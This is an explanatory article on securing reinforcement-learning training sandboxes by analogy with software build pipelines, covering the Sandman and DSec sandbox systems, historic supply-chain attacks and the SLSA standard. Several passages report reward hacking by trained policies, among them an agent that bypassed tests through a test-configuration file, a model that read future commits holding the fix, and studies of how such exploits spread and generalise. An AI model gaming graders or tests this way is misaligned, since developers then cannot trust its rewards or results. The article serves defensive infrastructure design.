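# Securing reinforcement learning training infrastructure as a hardened build pipeline

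## How a training run executes commands, and how that resembles a software build

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding the actions that lead to success. AI developers now apply it to language models that work at a command line, where the model reads files, edits code, installs software and runs tests until an automatic check passes or time runs out. Every attempt needs a computer on which the model's commands cannot harm anything else, so a training run starts many thousands of small isolated machines and discards each one after a few minutes or hours.

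A build pipeline is the automated system that turns source code and its dependencies into released software. Like a training run, it starts temporary machines, runs commands on them and keeps only the result. Software companies have used build pipelines for decades. Attackers have often targeted these pipelines, and engineers have written standards for protecting them. How much of that experience applies to training depends on how closely a training run resembles a build.

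### Reinforcement learning with a shell

The policy is the model being trained, and it chooses the actions. An episode, which many papers call a "rollout", is one attempt by the policy at one task, from first action to reward. The environment is everything the task supplies: files, software, services, instructions, and a grader. The grader is the program that turns the result of an episode into a number, the reward. The policy's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine.

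Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In their simplest example of an environment, the policy must fix a bug in a code repository with a failing test suite, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the policy must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates on a copy of the Airbnb website, and the grader checks the answer.

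Training repeats a loop, which *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the sandbox platform at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, divides into three stages. First, the current policy works in its sandbox, producing a trajectory of commands and outputs. The training framework then computes a reward from signals such as exit codes, printed output and test pass rates. Finally, the learning algorithm updates the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The updated weights go back to the servers that run the policy, and the next episodes begin. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, a proxy between the agent and the model records every token the model produces, along with its probability, because the trainer uses those records to adjust the weights. *SERA* (2026) notes that the model that generates the attempts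 also learns from them, a feature that matters for security.

### One episode, from task image to reward

Amazon's Sandman service creates sandboxes for training runs and removes them afterwards. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a software-engineering task through the service. Such a task consists of an issue (a written description of a bug or a missing feature), a code repository at a particular commit, a set of tests, and a task image, which is a packaged file system with the software the repository needs. A worker process outside the sandbox receives the task and requests a sandbox made from that image. Sandman hands over the sandbox once a small command server inside it answers a health check.

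The policy runs on GPUs elsewhere, and only text passes between it and the sandbox. The policy writes a command, the command server runs it in a shell, and the output goes back to the policy, which writes the next command. The shell stays open between calls, so directory changes and background processes persist from one command to the next. A sandbox spends most of its lifetime waiting for the policy to generate its next action, 74 to 91 percent in the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled.

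When the policy stops, the trainer extracts a patch containing the differences between the current repository and the original commit. The patch leaves out test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. The trainer then opens a second sandbox from the same image, restores the official tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The patch scores zero if it cannot be applied or fails the tests. Only the patch is carried into the second sandbox, so any system tools the policy altered or processes it left running in the first do not affect the grade. The policy can still cheat through code in the patch, because the tests execute that code.

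The trainer releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner, the component that adjusts the weights. A single reward is of little use alone. The Amazon team ran eight episodes per task and usually gave the learner four such groups at a time, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its original form, GRPO takes each episode's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one episode in eight passes the tests and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing episode then gets a weighting of roughly +2.6, and each of the others gets −0.4. If four of the eight pass, each pass gets only +1. The learner adjusts the weights to make the actions in positively weighted episodes more probable. A success therefore has more influence when it is rare, and a group in which every episode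 earns the same reward provides no signal.

### How many sandboxes

From 3 to 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, about 26,000 per run. Demand came in bursts. In one campaign, creation requests averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 per second when two runs started together.

DeepSeek operates DSec, a larger system, in several units of about 160 machines. One unit serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, nearly as many as Sandman created in two weeks. At peak, a unit holds around 380,000 sandboxes at once and creates more than 5,000 per second, and a single job may request 32,000. Half of the containers that Huang and colleagues sampled lasted longer than 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

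At this volume, nobody reads the commands as they run. A flaw that occurs once in a million sandboxes occurs about three times a day on one DSec unit.

### The parts of a build and their counterparts

The specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) describes how to protect builds and record what went into them. In the model on its *Build* terminology page, a tenant (the user who requests the build) gives the platform a few parameters, usually including a reference to a source repository. The platform's control plane reads the parameters, fetches an initial set of dependencies, prepares a build environment and starts the build inside it. The build runs the steps the tenant defined, may fetch more dependencies, and produces an artifact such as a program or a container image. From SLSA's second build level upward, the control plane also issues provenance, a record of what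 the artifact came from, which system made it and how. A signed statement of this kind, which others can check, is called an attestation.

Two properties make a build easier to verify. A hermetic build uses only inputs that its owner declared and fixed in advance, and fetches nothing from outside while it runs. A reproducible build produces bit-for-bit identical output whenever anyone repeats it with the same inputs. Engineers fix, or pin, an input by referring to it by its digest, a cryptographic hash of its content, because a name or version tag can later point to something else. Amazon's team pinned its task images by digest so that the policy's sandbox and the grading sandbox started from identical files.

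Google (2023) wrote in its security blog that a training process can be thought of as a "build" and training data as a "dependency", and concluded that SLSA needed no special extension for models. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, treated the training framework, model-architecture code and datasets as the sources and dependencies, and the model as the resulting package. They were more cautious about the comparison than the blog post, noting that developers often train in ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, that they sometimes load new data or code into a run already under way, and that a hermetic, reproducible build is much harder to achieve for models.

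Both Google texts cover training in general, in which a dataset goes in and a model comes out. The table below extends their comparison to policies that run commands, which neither text does. A record similar to build provenance already exists for episodes. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system in which a signer outside the agent's reach signs every command and network request. A verifier with no network connection then computes the reward from that record and the final state of the task's services.

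| Part of a software build | Counterpart in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Task definition | Sandman: an issue, a repository at a fixed commit, tests |
| Dependencies | Packages, tools and data | DSec: a base image, a task workspace and toolkits, stacked in layers |
| Control plane | Trainer and sandbox service | Sandman: the trainer and the component that creates and deletes sandboxes |
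| Build worker | Sandbox | DSec: a container, or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel) |
| Build steps | Commands the policy chooses | File edits, package installation, test runs |
| Artifact | Reward of an episode; updated weights of a run | Sandman: the test result, then the weights the learner computes from it |
| Provenance | Record of the episode | Ghosh: signed commands, network requests and end state |

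A build artifact has two counterparts in training, the reward and the weights, because each episode runs inside the larger training run. An episode turns a task into a reward, much as a build job turns source code into a package. The training run then uses many of these rewards to produce weights. Anyone or anything that corrupts an episode's reward has therefore tampered with an input to the build that produces the weights.

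### Where the comparison strains

Much of a build platform's work is keeping outsiders away from the build, whereas in training the danger comes from the build steps themselves. Yan and colleagues include the trainer, the graders and the cluster's control plane in their trusted base, the components that must behave correctly for the security claims to hold. They exclude the code their own models generate. DeepSeek's engineers also call agent execution untrustworthy, and allow only one path of communication between the GPU servers and the sandboxes.

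SLSA already describes the build tenant as untrusted and keeps the control plane outside the tenant's control, so the practice of isolating a workload from its platform transfers well to training. But a tenant defines the build steps beforehand, and a colleague can review them. In training, the policy chooses each command after receiving the output of the previous one, so the full script doesn't exist until the episode ends. Even without malice, a command can cause damage. On DSec, an agent once crashed the kernel by running an ordinary recursive text search from the root directory, which read a system file that triggered a kernel bug.

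The policy also learns, unlike a build script. If it breaks a rule and earns a reward for it, it becomes more likely to break that rule again. Earning reward by a route the task's author did not intend is called reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named robustness against it as the most important mark of a good environment. One described a model that looked up future commits in a repository, where the fix already existed.

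Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how such behaviour spreads. They recorded 325 training runs on programming puzzles, totalling more than 19 million episodes, in environments with two known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the episodes exploited a loophole. The rate of hacking before training did not reliably predict the onset, since some policies that seldom hacked at the start quickly found and amplified the exploit, while others with a higher initial rate took much longer. Onset came earlier with more episodes per task and when easy tasks preceded hard ones. The models were small, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so the timings may not carry over to the largest systems. The mechanism should carry over, because it follows from the arithmetic of GRPO. When one episode earns a reward by cheating and the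 honest attempts in its group all fail, that episode receives the +2.6 advantage.

The habit may also spread beyond the environment where the policy acquired it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B in an environment with an exploitable grader and then tested it on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. The model's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 0.03 before the reinforcement learning to 0.17 after it. If exploiting a gap in an infrastructure control earns reward, training produces a policy that exploits it more often. Closing every gap in advance is hard, and Deng and colleagues cite the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as an example.

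Another difficulty is inspecting the finished product. With enough effort, an analyst can work out what a compiled program does. Google's 2023 post treated a model as a similar case, since inspecting one is not enough to establish whether somebody has injected bad behaviour. In the white paper the next year, Chaudhuri and colleagues drew a sharper distinction, arguing that reverse engineering a binary is feasible, but nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights, and tests cover only a small fraction of possible inputs. Faults in a model also take longer to fix. A developer can correct a package's source and rebuild it at little cost, but a new training run is long and expensive.

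Both points make records kept during training more useful, because people can't tell from the finished weights what went wrong. They also make it better to check the reward than the weights. In Ghosh's design, the reward is a deterministic function of the signed record, so anyone who has the record can recompute the reward. This is close to what a reproducible build offers for a package.

### Why a sandbox may need the network

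A hermetic sandbox, one with no connection to the outside, would reduce many of these problems, but some tasks make it awkward to use one. In an account of Tencent's training sandboxes, gVisor (2026), a project that isolates containers from the host's kernel, describes a coding agent's work as running from dependency resolution through execution and test feedback to debugging. An agent that must learn to sort out a project's missing libraries needs a source for them, such as the public package index or a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores public packages for machines without internet access. DSec lets each task have its own egress policy, the rules that decide which outside destinations a sandbox may reach. Huang and colleagues' sample request allows PyPI, the Python package index, and denies NPM, its JavaScript counterpart. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes training a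 command-line agent in a setup that likewise blocks routes to existing solutions and upstream code while keeping legitimate dependencies within reach.

Browsing is another reason, though a weaker one than it seems. A policy learning to use websites has to load pages and press buttons, and as it explores, it will press some that nobody expected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says training must use a sandboxed copy of the site or a mock back end, and must not touch the live system before production. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a website replica, and one of their interviewees put the price of a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack at around $300,000. They were also told that many clones are too buggy to be useful.

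Tasks may also call services, such as a database, a chat system or a cloud provider's interface. These services can run alongside the sandbox. In the credential-rotation task that Ghosh released, for example, the agent uses a mock cloud in a neighbouring container, and nothing it sends leaves the test network.

Developers can move much of the rest into the image. *LEGO-RL* packages the test dependencies there so that grading doesn't depend on outside servers, and Sandman's default for software-engineering tasks now blocks all outgoing traffic except replies. Blocking the network can change a few grades. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference patches, the known solutions to a standard set of tasks, under different conditions, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox could not reach the network. In training, a policy that wrote one of those patches could have earned a different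 reward for the same code, depending on whether the sandbox had network access.

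## Compromised software builds, 1984 to 2024

Software developers usually review changes to the source code before accepting them, and they sign the released program so that users can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. In four well-documented cases, hostile code entered or ran between those two steps. Ken Thompson described the first in a lecture published in 1984. The other three were attacks on the companies SolarWinds (discovered in 2020) and Codecov (2021) and the open-source project xz Utils (2024).

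Each case has a hypothetical counterpart in reinforcement learning. The people who investigated the attacks did not draw these analogies.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Ken Thompson, who co-developed the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can add a backdoor, a hidden way in, to a program whose source code is clean. He presented the idea in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. The printed lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), builds up the attack in three stages.

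"Reflections on Trusting Trust" (Thompson, 1984) starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra text, which it also reproduces.

Thompson then turns to compilers written in the language they compile. His example is the symbol C programmers use for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. A compiler that doesn't recognize this symbol cannot compile source code that contains it, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles that. The new compiler recognizes the symbol, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. From then on the number 11 exists only in the compiled program, and each compiler passes it on to the next.

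A backdoor can persist in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that any Unix login program it compiled would accept a password he had chosen as well as the user's real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have become suspicious, so he added a second alteration, which inserted both alterations into the new copy whenever the compiler compiled itself. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and deleted the alterations from the source. Every compiler then built from the clean source still contained the backdoor.

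Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect anyone from untrusted code. Until then, a programmer could reasonably have believed that reading the source of the login program, and if necessary of the compiler, would show what the software did. Thompson added that the attack would have worked equally well in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that the lower the level, the harder it would be to detect. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

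Thompson had also tried the backdoor on colleagues. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post by the programmer Russ Cox, dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, at least eight years before the lecture. Thompson sent Cox the files, which contain 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and Cox ran them on a simulated Unix machine of the period. In the 1970s a group at Bell Labs had copied the backdoored compiler, and the group's login program eventually acquired the backdoor too. A bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, which alerted the group to a problem. They stopped the backdoor from reproducing itself and ended up with a clean compiler, though by Thompson's account they never worked out what they had found. He says the backdoor never left the laboratory.

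There is now a defence, diverse double-compiling, which Cox describes. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one, although its machine code will differ. The investigator then compiles the same source with both the new compiler and the suspect one, and the two outputs should match bit for bit. If they do, either the suspect and independent compilers are both clean or they contain the same backdoor, which is unlikely when they have separate origins. The method works only if the build is reproducible. In Cox's demonstration, two copies of the compiler differed only because the output included the source file's name.

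A changed grader would have a similar effect in training. If the grader that runs differs from the one people reviewed, it can reward the wrong behaviour in every task it scores, and inspecting the tasks would show nothing unusual. Correcting the grader would not remove what the policy had already learned, much as cleaning the compiler's source did not remove the backdoor from the compiled program.

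### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, which companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In 2020 it sent customers Orion updates containing a backdoor that none of its developers had written. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike of malware from a SolarWinds build server, explains how the backdoor got into the updates.

The malware monitored the server for compilations of Orion. When one started, it replaced a single source file with a version that contained the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. A failed build would have prompted the developers to investigate, so the malware swapped the file only if its hash matched that of the version the attackers had prepared for. The inserted code also suppressed compiler warnings that might have drawn attention in the build log. A scheduled task restarted the malware whenever the server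 rebooted.

SolarWinds then signed the result as it would any other release. The security company FireEye found SolarWinds' genuine signature, dated 24 March 2020, on the backdoored component. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation and disguised its network traffic as Orion's. A customer who tested the update for a few days before deploying it would probably have seen nothing wrong.

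In October 2019, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the attackers tested whether they could insert code. They began inserting the backdoor on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems in June, still undetected. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, almost ten months after the first insertion. It later identified two customer support cases that may have been connected. SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security companies had investigated one of them without finding the cause.

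FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own offices. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the first sign was an alert in late November that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often register a second phone when popular new models come out, but FireEye's staff followed up and found that the employee had not registered this one. More than 100 people worked on the investigation. After exhausting almost every other lead, they took apart the SolarWinds software on one of their servers, which few other SolarWinds customers could have done. The job involved 3,500 executable files and over a million lines of assembly code (Breaking Defense, 2021).

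Before this attack, customers commonly assumed that software with a vendor's valid signature contained only that vendor's code. About five months into its investigation, SolarWinds reported that the attackers had never modified its source code repository, so a reviewer could have read every line there without finding the backdoor. The signature was also valid, but it showed only that SolarWinds had released the file and that nobody had changed it afterwards, not that the file came from the reviewed source.

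According to the same update, up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. Customers who had installed an affected version of Orion on a server without internet access were safe, because the block on outgoing traffic kept the backdoor from contacting its operators.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three. SolarWinds has also stopped using long-lived build machines. Its new system creates a machine for each task, destroys it afterwards and keeps a signed record of every step.

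A sandbox kept after its task ends is the training equivalent of that build server. If a trainer reused one sandbox for several episodes, a background process or altered tool left over from the first could affect the rewards of the later ones, regardless of which commands the policy ran in them. Sandman avoids this by deleting its sandboxes after each episode.

### Codecov

The attack on Codecov stole data from customers' build machines without changing the programs built on them. Codecov measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Customers' build jobs downloaded a script, the Bash Uploader, from Codecov's website and ran it to send Codecov their results. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports that an attacker added one line to this script, which sent the job's environment variables and the source repository's address to a server outside Codecov's control. Environment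 variables are settings that any program in the job can read, and developers often use them to supply passwords and access tokens.

To change the script, the attacker needed a key to the storage account that held it. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces that key to a container image the company had published for customers who run its software themselves. A container image consists of layers, each recording the changes made in one build step. The key was in an intermediate layer, where anyone who downloaded the image could extract it.

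The attack went unseen from 31 January to 1 April 2021. Codecov counted 108 separate windows in which customers could have received the altered script, so someone who inspected a single download might well have seen the correct version. On 1 April a customer calculated the digest of their downloaded script, found that it differed from the one Codecov published on GitHub, and reported the mismatch. Codecov had always offered this check but admitted it had never documented it properly. It repaired the script at once and notified affected customers on 15 April. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an alert, *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), urging them to follow the company's instructions.

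A customer's exposure depended on what its jobs contained. At HashiCorp, which makes software for managing servers, the script for reporting test coverage exposed the key that signs the company's releases. Anyone holding that key could make a malicious release look genuine. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) announced a replacement key and warned customers who verify signatures that they might need to update their procedures. HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had altered its code or programs.

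The Python Cryptographic Authority, a group that maintains cryptography packages, ran Codecov in many of its test jobs but was unharmed. Gaynor (2021) explained in *codecov security incident*, on the day of the disclosure, that none of those jobs had access to secrets and that the group did not use Codecov in the jobs that produced its releases.

The attack showed that a build job gives every program it runs the same access, even a coverage script, which many developers had considered minor because it contributes nothing to the finished product. It also showed that a compromised build can do serious damage even when its output is correct. A hermetic build would not have fetched the script during the run, and the script could not have sent anything out without a network connection.

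The counterpart in training is a sandbox that holds credentials and has open outbound network access. The policy, or any package it installs, can read the credentials and send them to an outside server. The reward may still look normal, because the grader checks the solution to the task and not the sandbox's network traffic.

### xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024 the developer Andres Freund reported that recent releases contained a backdoor affecting SSH, the standard method of logging in to a computer remotely. His message, Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes how the attacker had divided the backdoor between two places.

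Most of the hostile code was in the public repository, hidden in two compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were only in the release archive, the copy of the source that Linux distributions download to build their own packages. During the build, those instructions extracted the hidden code and changed how the compression library compiled. Someone who built xz from the repository got a clean library.

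Many people who built xz from the archive got a copy without the backdoor, because the malicious instructions took effect only on one common type of processor, and only when the build was producing a package for Debian or for distributions that use the RPM format. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The SSH server does not use the xz library directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify the server in a way that loads it. Once loaded, the backdoor intercepted a function that the server uses to check login keys.

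The attacker was one of the project's maintainers. According to Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025), a developer using the name Jia Tan had spent two years earning trust through many contributions. Freund thought it less likely that someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, because the developer had discussed supposed fixes for the backdoor's side effects on several mailing lists. Within hours of the disclosure, Liguori (2024) warned in *Re*, a reply on the same list, that the attacker clearly had the key used to sign releases and that even older archives were therefore suspect.

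Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the first affected release, 5.6.0, to late February and the second, 5.6.1, to 9 March, so the backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks. Freund, who by his own account is not a security researcher, had noticed that SSH logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processor time. He measured failed logins at 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also been reporting problems. He first suspected Debian's package, then found the fault in the original release. By then, most of the distributions that had adopted the new versions had included them only in pre-release editions.

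Public review of open-source code, which developers often argue will expose any backdoor, works only if people read the same code that distributions build. For xz, the release archive differed from the repository by a few lines, which were enough to enable the backdoor. Comparing the two would have revealed the difference, but a reviewer might have dismissed it because release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks.

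Copies of the backdoor remained in circulation long after the disclosure. In August 2025 Binarly reported more than 35 container images on Docker Hub, a public image library, that still contained it. Twelve were Debian images, and the rest had inherited the backdoor from them. Judging by their names, at least two of the rest were for running automated build jobs. Binarly had searched only a small part of the library, which has nearly 12 million repositories, so the true number is probably higher. The practical danger is limited because an attacker would need the backdoor's private key and network access to a container running an SSH server. But a developer who had pinned one of these images by digest to keep a build's inputs fixed would have gone on using the backdoored version.

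The counterpart in training is an environment image that differs from its reviewed definition. Developers review the definition, a file that lists what goes into the image, but sandboxes start from the image itself. If the image contains an altered test tool that the file does not mention, every episode that starts from that image will run the tool.

### The interval between source and signature

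Reviewing source code and signing the finished program do not check the build process in between. A reader of Thompson's compiler source or SolarWinds' repository would have found nothing. The xz repository contained a clue, since no test in version 5.6.0 used the supposed test files, but nobody acted on it for five weeks. SolarWinds' signature was valid, and the xz attacker had a valid key. The Codecov case is weaker evidence about signatures, because the company published only a digest for its script and began signing its uploader after the attack.

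Three of the four discoveries began with a side effect: a growing file, an unexpected phone and a slow login. Only Codecov's customer found the tampering with a check designed for that purpose, which compared two copies of the same thing obtained by separate routes. Diverse double-compiling and SolarWinds' three build environments use the same principle. The method is sound, but Cox observed in 2023 that almost nobody checks whether the programs they receive match the source code, even when it is available.

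Repeating a training episode also cannot confirm what happened in the first one, because a policy that attempts the same task twice will usually choose different commands. Verification therefore depends more on a record of the episode. A developer who reviewed every task definition and signed the final weights would still not know what happened in the millions of sandboxes that produced the rewards.

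## Build integrity standards, 2013 to 2026

Reviewing source code and signing releases left the build itself unchecked. Since 2013, software developers have tried to close that gap by making builds repeatable, so that other people can check the result, and by keeping signed records of how each build ran. The SLSA specification originally included both at its highest level. Its current version includes only the records and a well-isolated machine to produce them.

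### Repeating the build

Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, began a project in 2013 to make its packages reproducible. Two builds of the same source usually differ in small ways, because the tools write the current time into the output or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Debian's developers found and removed these differences. Once a package is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it from the published source and compare its digest with that of the official version. If an attacker has tampered with the official build machine, the digests will differ.

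SLSA distinguishes a reproducible build from a "verified reproducible" one, in which two or more independent platforms have run the build and obtained the same result. Reproducibility protects users only once someone has rebuilt the package and compared the results.

SLSA doesn't require this method and lists its limits as the reason. Rebuilders start from the same source and dependencies, so they cannot expose anything malicious in those. Someone who rebuilt Debian's xz package from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. The rebuilders must also be independent of one another, because an attacker who finds a flaw in pipeline software that they all run can compromise all of them. A company that keeps its source private has to show it to outsiders or run several build systems of its own, which SLSA describes as probably too expensive. SolarWinds chose to run several after it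 was attacked.

### Fixing the inputs

A build is hard to repeat if it downloads the newest version of each library. Hermetic build tools avoid this by making developers declare the inputs first. Nix, a package manager from 2003, labels each package with a hash of all its inputs, including the compiler and the build script. On Linux it runs builds without network access by default, except for downloads whose digest the author has declared. In Bazel, which Google released as open source in 2015, each build step lists the files it needs, and a step that tries to read an undeclared project file normally fails. Tools installed on the machine can still affect a Bazel build unless the developers declare those too.

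SLSA 0.1, the first version, defined hermetic builds strictly. Developers had to declare every source, dependency and build step in advance by an immutable reference. A trusted part of the build service, rather than the build script, had to fetch and verify these inputs. The service then had to block network access while the build steps ran. But SLSA described this block as "best effort". It should discourage a reasonable team from relying on the network but "need not stop a determined adversary", and an ordinary container was enough.

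A hermetic tool also can't prove to an outsider that it ran as described. VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations*, part of a guide to Bazel, explains that Bazel's records cover the work it planned and the results. The system that launched Bazel has to supply the builder's identity, and the system that stores the finished files has to supply their digests. Someone then has to combine this information into one statement that others can verify.

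### Signing the steps

In 2019, researchers at New York University and elsewhere published in-toto, a framework for linking signed records of the steps that produce a software release. The project owner signs a layout that lists the steps from source to release and whose keys may sign for each. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the digests of its input and output files. A verifier checks the signatures, then confirms that the files leaving one step match those entering the next. If someone swaps a file between testing and packaging, the digests no longer match.

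These records don't cover what happens within a step. The SolarWinds malware swapped the source file only during compilation, so a record of the files before and after would have looked normal.

All this signing requires keys, and keys can leak, as HashiCorp found when the altered Codecov script exposed its release key. Sigstore, a project the Linux Foundation announced in 2021, lets developers sign without keeping a long-term key. An automated build uses it as follows:

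1. The build job obtains an identity token from the service it runs on, such as GitHub. The token identifies the job's repository and workflow, the file that defines the automated job.
2. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for about ten minutes.
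4. The job signs its artifact and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no changes, records the signature and the time.

The log lets a verifier confirm later that the job signed while its certificate was valid. It also lets a project's owners detect signatures they didn't make, but only if they check it. Sigstore leaves attackers no long-term key to steal, but anyone who obtains the token while it is valid can sign as that job.

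### SLSA's three Build levels

in-toto supplies a general format for signed statements, and SLSA specifies what a statement about a build must contain and how far a verifier can rely on it. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the specification in November 2025. Its Build levels run from 1 to 3, with level 0 for software that meets no requirements. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

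| Requirement | From level | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable platform | 1 | The software's producer chooses a build platform capable of the intended level |
| Consistent process | 1 | The producer builds in the same way each time, so that verifiers know what to expect |
| Distribution | 1 | The producer supplies the provenance to users, or the package registry does so |
| Provenance exists | 1 | The platform generates a record that identifies the output by digest and describes how the build made it |
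| Hosted | 2 | The build runs on a hosted platform and not on somebody's own computer |
| Provenance is authentic | 2 | The control plane generates the record, and users can verify its signature |
| Provenance is unforgeable | 3 | The build steps cannot reach the signing key or alter the record |
| Isolated | 3 | Nothing outside the build influences it unless the build requests it |

Level 1 is mainly for catching mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the official repository. The record doesn't have to be signed, so it is trivial to forge.

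At SLSA level 2, a signature protects the package and its record from changes after the build. The platform must also have some control that prevents its users from tampering with the record, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control. Level 2 is meant to deter people who have something to lose, such as an employee who might be fired.

Level 3 deals with tampering during the build, when the attacker may already be running code on the build machine. The signing key must be in a secure store that only the platform's own service account can use, and the build machine must have no access to it. The control plane must generate or verify every field in the provenance, which must list every external parameter.

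SLSA makes an exception for the output's digest, which the build may report itself. According to SLSA, a false report does no harm because any build could produce a given file by copying it from its inputs. If a build of an unofficial repository reports the official package's digest as its own output, its provenance still names the unofficial repository, so the verifier rejects it.

The isolation requirement consists of five guarantees:

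- A build cannot access the platform's secrets.
- Two builds running at the same time cannot influence each other.
- A build cannot leave anything behind that affects a later one, so each build gets a new environment.
- A build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output must be the same whether or not the build uses the cache.
- The platform offers no service through which someone could influence a build remotely, unless the provenance records every such interaction.

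SLSA illustrates these with several failures. On one hypothetical platform, all of a project's builds share a machine and a user account. A malicious build waits for another to start and swaps its source files, so the second build's provenance lists source that the build did not use. On another platform, one build replaces a standard build tool, and the next build on the same machine runs the replacement. Caches are harder to protect because they exist so that later builds can reuse earlier work. SLSA recommends identifying each cache entry by everything that went into it, including the compiler and its options. It also requires either that only the control plane can write to the cache or that every entry has its own level 3 provenance.

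The guarantees apply even between builds of the same project, so they are stricter than the usual practice of separating one customer from another. They are also more useful for training, where every episode in a run belongs to the same developer.

Level 3 is "limited to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely". It places no requirements on the build's own steps, which may download code as they run or send work to an outside machine, and it doesn't cover a dishonest platform administrator. A package's level also doesn't depend on its dependencies, so a level 3 package may include libraries with no provenance. SLSA's designers left dependencies out so that a project could improve its own builds without waiting for every supplier to do the same.

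### What became of the hermetic and reproducible requirements

Version 0.1, published in June 2021, had a fourth level. It required two-person approval of every source change, a hermetic build and a complete list of dependencies. It also required a reproducible build, or a justification for why the build could not be reproducible.

SLSA dropped this level from its first stable version, published in April 2023. It explained that it had deferred several ideas, including hermetic builds, to release the standard in a reasonable time. Hermetic builds require substantial changes to the platform and to every individual build. Version 1.2 restored two-person review as the top level of the Source Track, a separate set of requirements for source code, but did not restore the requirements for hermetic and reproducible builds. SLSA's *Future directions* lists these, together with pinned dependencies,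 as requirements that "may or may not" be part of a future Build level 4.

Even SLSA level 3 provenance can have an incomplete list of dependencies, because level 3 does not require a hermetic build. A hermetic build blocks undeclared dependencies, so its list is complete. In other builds, the platform may record only some of the dependencies, which SLSA accepts as a best effort. Level 3 provenance is therefore strong evidence of who built a package and from which repository, but weaker evidence of what else went into it.

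### A provenance statement and its verification

The table below shows a shortened provenance statement for a small program. The repository, branch and commit come from an example in SLSA's documentation, and the other values are illustrative.

| Field | Example | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | hello-world.tar.gz, SHA-256 digest 4be1… | The digest equals that of the downloaded file |
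| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | The statement is in the expected format |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | The verifier trusts this builder, and the signer is one that may sign for it |
| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | The type is the expected one, because it determines what the parameters mean |
| External parameters | Repository octocat/hello-world, branch main | Every value matches what the verifier expects for this package, and there are no unknown parameters |
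| Internal parameters | Settings chosen by the platform | Nothing, because the verifier already trusts the platform |
| Resolved dependencies | Commit 7fd1a60b… of the repository | Optional |
| Run details | Run number, start and finish times | Nothing, but investigators may need them |

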